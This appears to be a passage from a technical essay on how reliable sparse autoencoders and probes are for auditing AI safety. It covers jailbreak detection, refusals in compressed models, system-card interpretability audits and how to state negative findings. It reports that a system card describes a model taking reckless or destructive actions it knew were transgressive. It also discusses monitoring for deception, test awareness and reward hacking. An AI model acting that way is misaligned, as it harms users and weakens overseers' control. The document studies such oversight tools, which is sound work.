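A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, for example to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes on the original activations with probes that used SAEs. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

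The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The table's first row gives the score of a linear probe on the original activations. The other rows give the drop in score when the probe used an SAE's reconstructions.

| Activations the probe reads | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
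| Original | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Reconstruction, public SAE | 0.0009 lower | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Reconstruction, SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 lower | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |

The reconstruction seemed to preserve nearly everything on familiar kinds of prompt, but the public SAE's loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar ones. The original probe ranked about one pair in 1,000 wrongly, compared with about one in 20 for the probe on reconstructions. An auditor who tested only familiar prompts would have missed almost all of this.

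Probes that used a few SAE features also did worse. A probe on a single feature could not fit the training prompts. About 20 features were enough for familiar prompts, but performance again fell on the new ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe with only a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They suggest that the SAE may lack some of the directions that make up harmful intent, or may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly on this test.

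The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The researchers noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated the two classes detected question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from what the SAE had revealed. The team still gave SAE research a lower priority, citing similar results from other groups.

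One of those groups was Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), whose *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared SAE probes with strong simple methods. The simple methods matched SAEs even at finding accidental patterns and low-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that newer SAE designs have improved reconstruction loss, but that this loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

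### Later results, including some that favour SAEs

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested this more directly with six SAEs at one location in Gemma 3 1B. For 1,800 combinations of prompt and SAE per task, it compared FVU with two measures of how poorly the SAE's features account for behaviour when their effects combine. The correlations lay between −0.11 and 0.03, but would have been strongly positive if FVU were a good guide. A measure based on how the features' effects combine did better, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.43. The tasks were copying, subject-verb agreement and choosing between two names, so the result may not hold for refusals.

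SAEs have done better at preventing harmful answers than at detecting harmful prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used public SAEs, not trained for this purpose, to choose features and steer models away from complying with jailbreaks. The features were chosen using jailbreaks that contain the harmful request word for word, but the method outperformed the alternatives even against attacks that reword the request.

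This doesn't contradict the DeepMind result, because steering can change the original activation along a feature's direction without replacing it with the reconstruction. Whatever the SAE misses can then stay in place. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, distinguishes claims about prediction, control and mechanism. Claims about prediction and control need fair comparisons with other methods. A claim about mechanism must also be about the computation the unmodified model performs, and a successful intervention may instead work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The jailbreak study therefore supports using SAEs as a defence, but it is weaker evidence about why models refuse.

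Researchers can also train an SAE on the behaviour they want to study, as Kissane and colleagues recommend when a general one falls short. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) trained one for Llama 3.2 3B on 134,218 prompts, exactly half of them harmful. Under the simple model at the start of this section, an even split maximises the variance from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Of the SAE's 12,288 features, 75 differed clearly between the two kinds of prompt. However, an auditor has to know in advance which behaviour to look for.

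Features chosen this way can still reflect quirks of the dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that SAE features used to classify malicious prompts also pick up dataset-specific shortcuts, similar to the question marks in DeepMind's work.

Ordinary probes were near-perfect in the DeepMind comparison, but they do worse on some other tests. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 99% on one benchmark but only 83% and 84% on two others (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

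These studies test whether a chosen set of features captures a behaviour. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that the reconstruction error can carry behaviour that the monitored features do not capture.

### Compressed models

Developers often compress a model before deploying it. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each, and pruning sets some of them to zero. The result is a network close to the original, so the neighbourhood argument from the section on backward error applies, and a safety finding about the original carries over only if it holds with enough margin.

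Average performance is a poor check on whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and compression lowers the refusal rate on those requests from 98% to 78%, the model's overall rate of acceptable answers falls by only 0.02 percentage points.

Some compression methods choose what to remove by a similar average. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, analyse how pruning affects SAEs that researchers trained on the original model. If pruning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, they measure the damage by the average squared change in the layer's output, which they call the perturbation energy:

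ε² = Σ λ_i ‖ΔW v_i‖²

The v_i are the principal directions of the layer's inputs, and λ_i is the mean squared size of the inputs along each one. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, ignores the λ_i. Wanda and SparseGPT take them into account and preserved the SAEs' behaviour much better. Middle layers were the most sensitive with every method.

The same formula suggests that pruning could remove a rare safety signal. This is an inference, since Gupte and colleagues tested SAE quality, not refusals. Suppose an input direction has a value of 10 on one prompt in 1,000 and zero on the rest, and the layer passes it on at the same size. If pruning deletes this connection, the output moves by 10 on each of those rare prompts, but the perturbation energy rises by only 10² / 1,000 = 0.1. Moving the output by about 0.3 on every prompt would add the same energy, so a method that minimises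 the energy would score these two changes about the same. In the experiments, Wanda and SparseGPT estimated the inputs from 128 samples of web text, which could easily contain no request that a chat model should refuse.

An SAE might not reveal the loss. Gupte and colleagues prove that its error on a pruned activation x′ satisfies

‖x′ − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − f(x)‖ + (1 + L) ‖x′ − x‖

where x is the original activation, f is the SAE and L is its Lipschitz constant. Such a constant exists for ReLU SAEs but not for TopK ones, because of the jumps described earlier. A small right-hand side means that the SAE still reconstructs the pruned model's activations well. It doesn't mean that the pruned model still has the refusal signal, because an SAE can accurately reconstruct an activation from which the signal has disappeared. The researchers also warn that an overall SAE score of 0.99 is compatible with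 5% of the features behaving incorrectly.

Refusals with a large margin should survive moderate compression. Suppose a reply begins with either a refusal or an answer, and compression shifts the difference between their logits by 1 in favour of the answer. A refusal probability of 99.9% in the original model then falls to 99.7%, while one of 55% falls to 31%. A test containing only blatantly harmful requests could therefore show hardly any change even if the refusal rate on borderline requests fell sharply. Felicio's measurements on compressed models are consistent with this, although they were not specific to refusals.

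The signal for harmful requests also held up fairly well under further training. In four model families, *Linear Probes Transfer* applied probes trained on a base model to two models derived from it, a reasoning model and a chat model. The probes ranked prompts about as well as before, even though the direction they rely on had rotated by up to 35°. A vector rotated by 35° keeps 82% of its length along the original direction, which helps explain why the old probes still worked. However, a threshold chosen on one dataset did not transfer to another, so anyone who reuses a probe has to recalibrate it.

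Even if a compressed model keeps the internal signal that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, it may not refuse the harmful ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared the base version of Llama 3 8B with two versions that had received safety training. Linear probes readily separated 300 harmful prompts from 300 harmless ones, although the models differed in how safely they answered. The paper notes that this doesn't show that the models' responses depend on the difference. To find out whether a compressed model still refuses, a developer has to give it harmful requests, including borderline ones, and compare its answers with the original model's.

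### What system cards report

Developers publish system cards with their models to describe the safety tests they ran. At Anthropic, internal analysis has quickly become part of these tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, describes the company's first use of mechanistic interpretability tools in such an assessment. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" SAE features, attribution graphs and other internal methods. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview had a full section on the model's internals.

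*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the April card, reports that Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, using a snapshot from late in training. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to *Section 4b*, from the same summary, Anthropic monitored a sample of transcripts for features related to deception, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

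Each of these choices limits what a negative result could show. An SAE at one layer can't show computation that happens only in later layers. An SAE trained on a snapshot of the model may lack features for what the model learned afterwards. Monitoring a list of features can reveal only the concepts on the list, and a sample of transcripts may not include the ones that matter.

Positive results are less vulnerable. If a feature for manipulation activates and interventions confirm its role, it doesn't matter much that the SAE fails to explain some other part of the activation. But a measured frequency still depends on the tool's accuracy. In the Mythos Preview audit, the model showed signs of recognising a test without saying so in about 6.5% of turns. If the tool detects a fraction d of real cases and raises a false alarm in a fraction f of the others, the true rate is

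(observed rate − f) / (d − f)

An observed rate of 6.5% corresponds to a true rate of about 1.8% if d = 90% and f = 5%, but about 9.3% if d = 60% and f = 1%. These values of d and f don't come from Anthropic, but they show how much the conclusion depends on error rates separate from the SAE's reconstruction error.

A positive result also depends on what the features mean. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. A feature for wrongdoing could activate because the model is taking the rule into account, or only because the text describes a forbidden action. Deciding between these explanations requires interventions for which they predict different results, as in the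 malware example in the previous section.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes training one copy of Claude to explain an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from those words. An explanation counts as good if the reconstruction error is low, because nobody can directly check what an activation encodes.

As in the refusal calculation, an explanation that left out a direction with 0.5% of the variance would raise the FVU by at most half a percentage point, so training would do little to correct the omission. The two copies could also come to use phrases in ways a human reader would misunderstand, as long as the second copy could still reconstruct the activation. Accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries a lot of information about the activation, but showing that a particular sentence is true requires separate evidence.

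The cards sometimes conclude that a problem is absent. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card to give the alignment risk as "very low" instead of "low", matching the rest of the document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, refers to that rating and says that Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This statement summarises a broad assessment, not internal analysis alone. Read literally, it describes the model, but the evidence is what a particular set of tests found.

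### Stating what was examined

How much an audit has to prove depends on the decision it supports. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for making very capable AI safe. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Its two main defences against misaligned AI are training the model well and limiting the harm the model could do if training fails. Interpretability is an "enabler" that can strengthen these defences, which is a much less demanding role than proving that a model has no dangerous mechanism.

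In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that a safety case should show that each simplification in its model of a system is "true enough" for the decision at hand, since every useful model is false in some respects. They also propose that decision-makers record what they don't understand and whether it matters. They tried the method on two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but have not yet tested whether it improves real decision-makers' understanding.

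Under this standard, the same SAE could be acceptable for one decision and not for another. An SAE that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained might be accurate enough for choosing which transcripts a person should read first, since missing a transcript does little harm if other checks exist. It would not be accurate enough for ruling out a mechanism that depends on 0.5% of the variance.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 review, Barez, Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers report what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations they examined, and with which tools. For example, researchers who searched only the 10% of nodes and edges with the highest attribution scores should report that they found no deception circuit there, not that the model has none. Barez, Wu and colleagues add that a mechanism missing from a replacement model may still be present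 in the original. They also recommend supporting internal analysis with behavioural tests, attempts to provoke failures and, where possible, formal proofs.

Even their example leaves out the set of prompts. This matters because a search of every node and edge by attribution score would miss a date-triggered circuit, like the one in the section on backward error, if none of the prompts contained the date.

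*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a study of how language models answer questions, similarly argues that a missing entry justifies the answer "no" only if the list is complete and covers the question. A complete list of an SAE's active features covers only the features that SAE learned, so it can't show whether the model represents a concept the SAE never learned.

The next table applies the advice to three kinds of evidence discussed in this section. The numbers are invented.

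| Evidence | Claim that goes too far | Claim that states what was examined |
|---|---|---|
| Search of attribution graphs | The model has no deception circuit. | On these 500 prompts, we found no deception circuit among the 10% of nodes and edges with the highest attribution scores. |
| One SAE applied to sampled transcripts | The model did not recognise that it was being tested. | In 2,000 sampled transcripts, none of these 12 features at this layer exceeded its threshold. The SAE's FVU on the same transcripts was 20%. |
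| Refusal test of a compressed model | Compression did not affect safety. | The compressed model refused as many of these 300 harmful requests as the original did. A hundred of them were borderline. |

A detection rate would make the first two claims more informative. Suppose an auditor, before testing, gives a 10% chance that a model has a certain mechanism, and the tool never raises false alarms. If the tool finds the mechanism half the time when it is present, a negative result lowers the chance only to 5.3%. If it finds the mechanism 99% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Researchers can estimate the rate by training known mechanisms into copies of the model and counting how many the tool finds. The estimate applies only to mechanisms similar to the planted ones, which may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.
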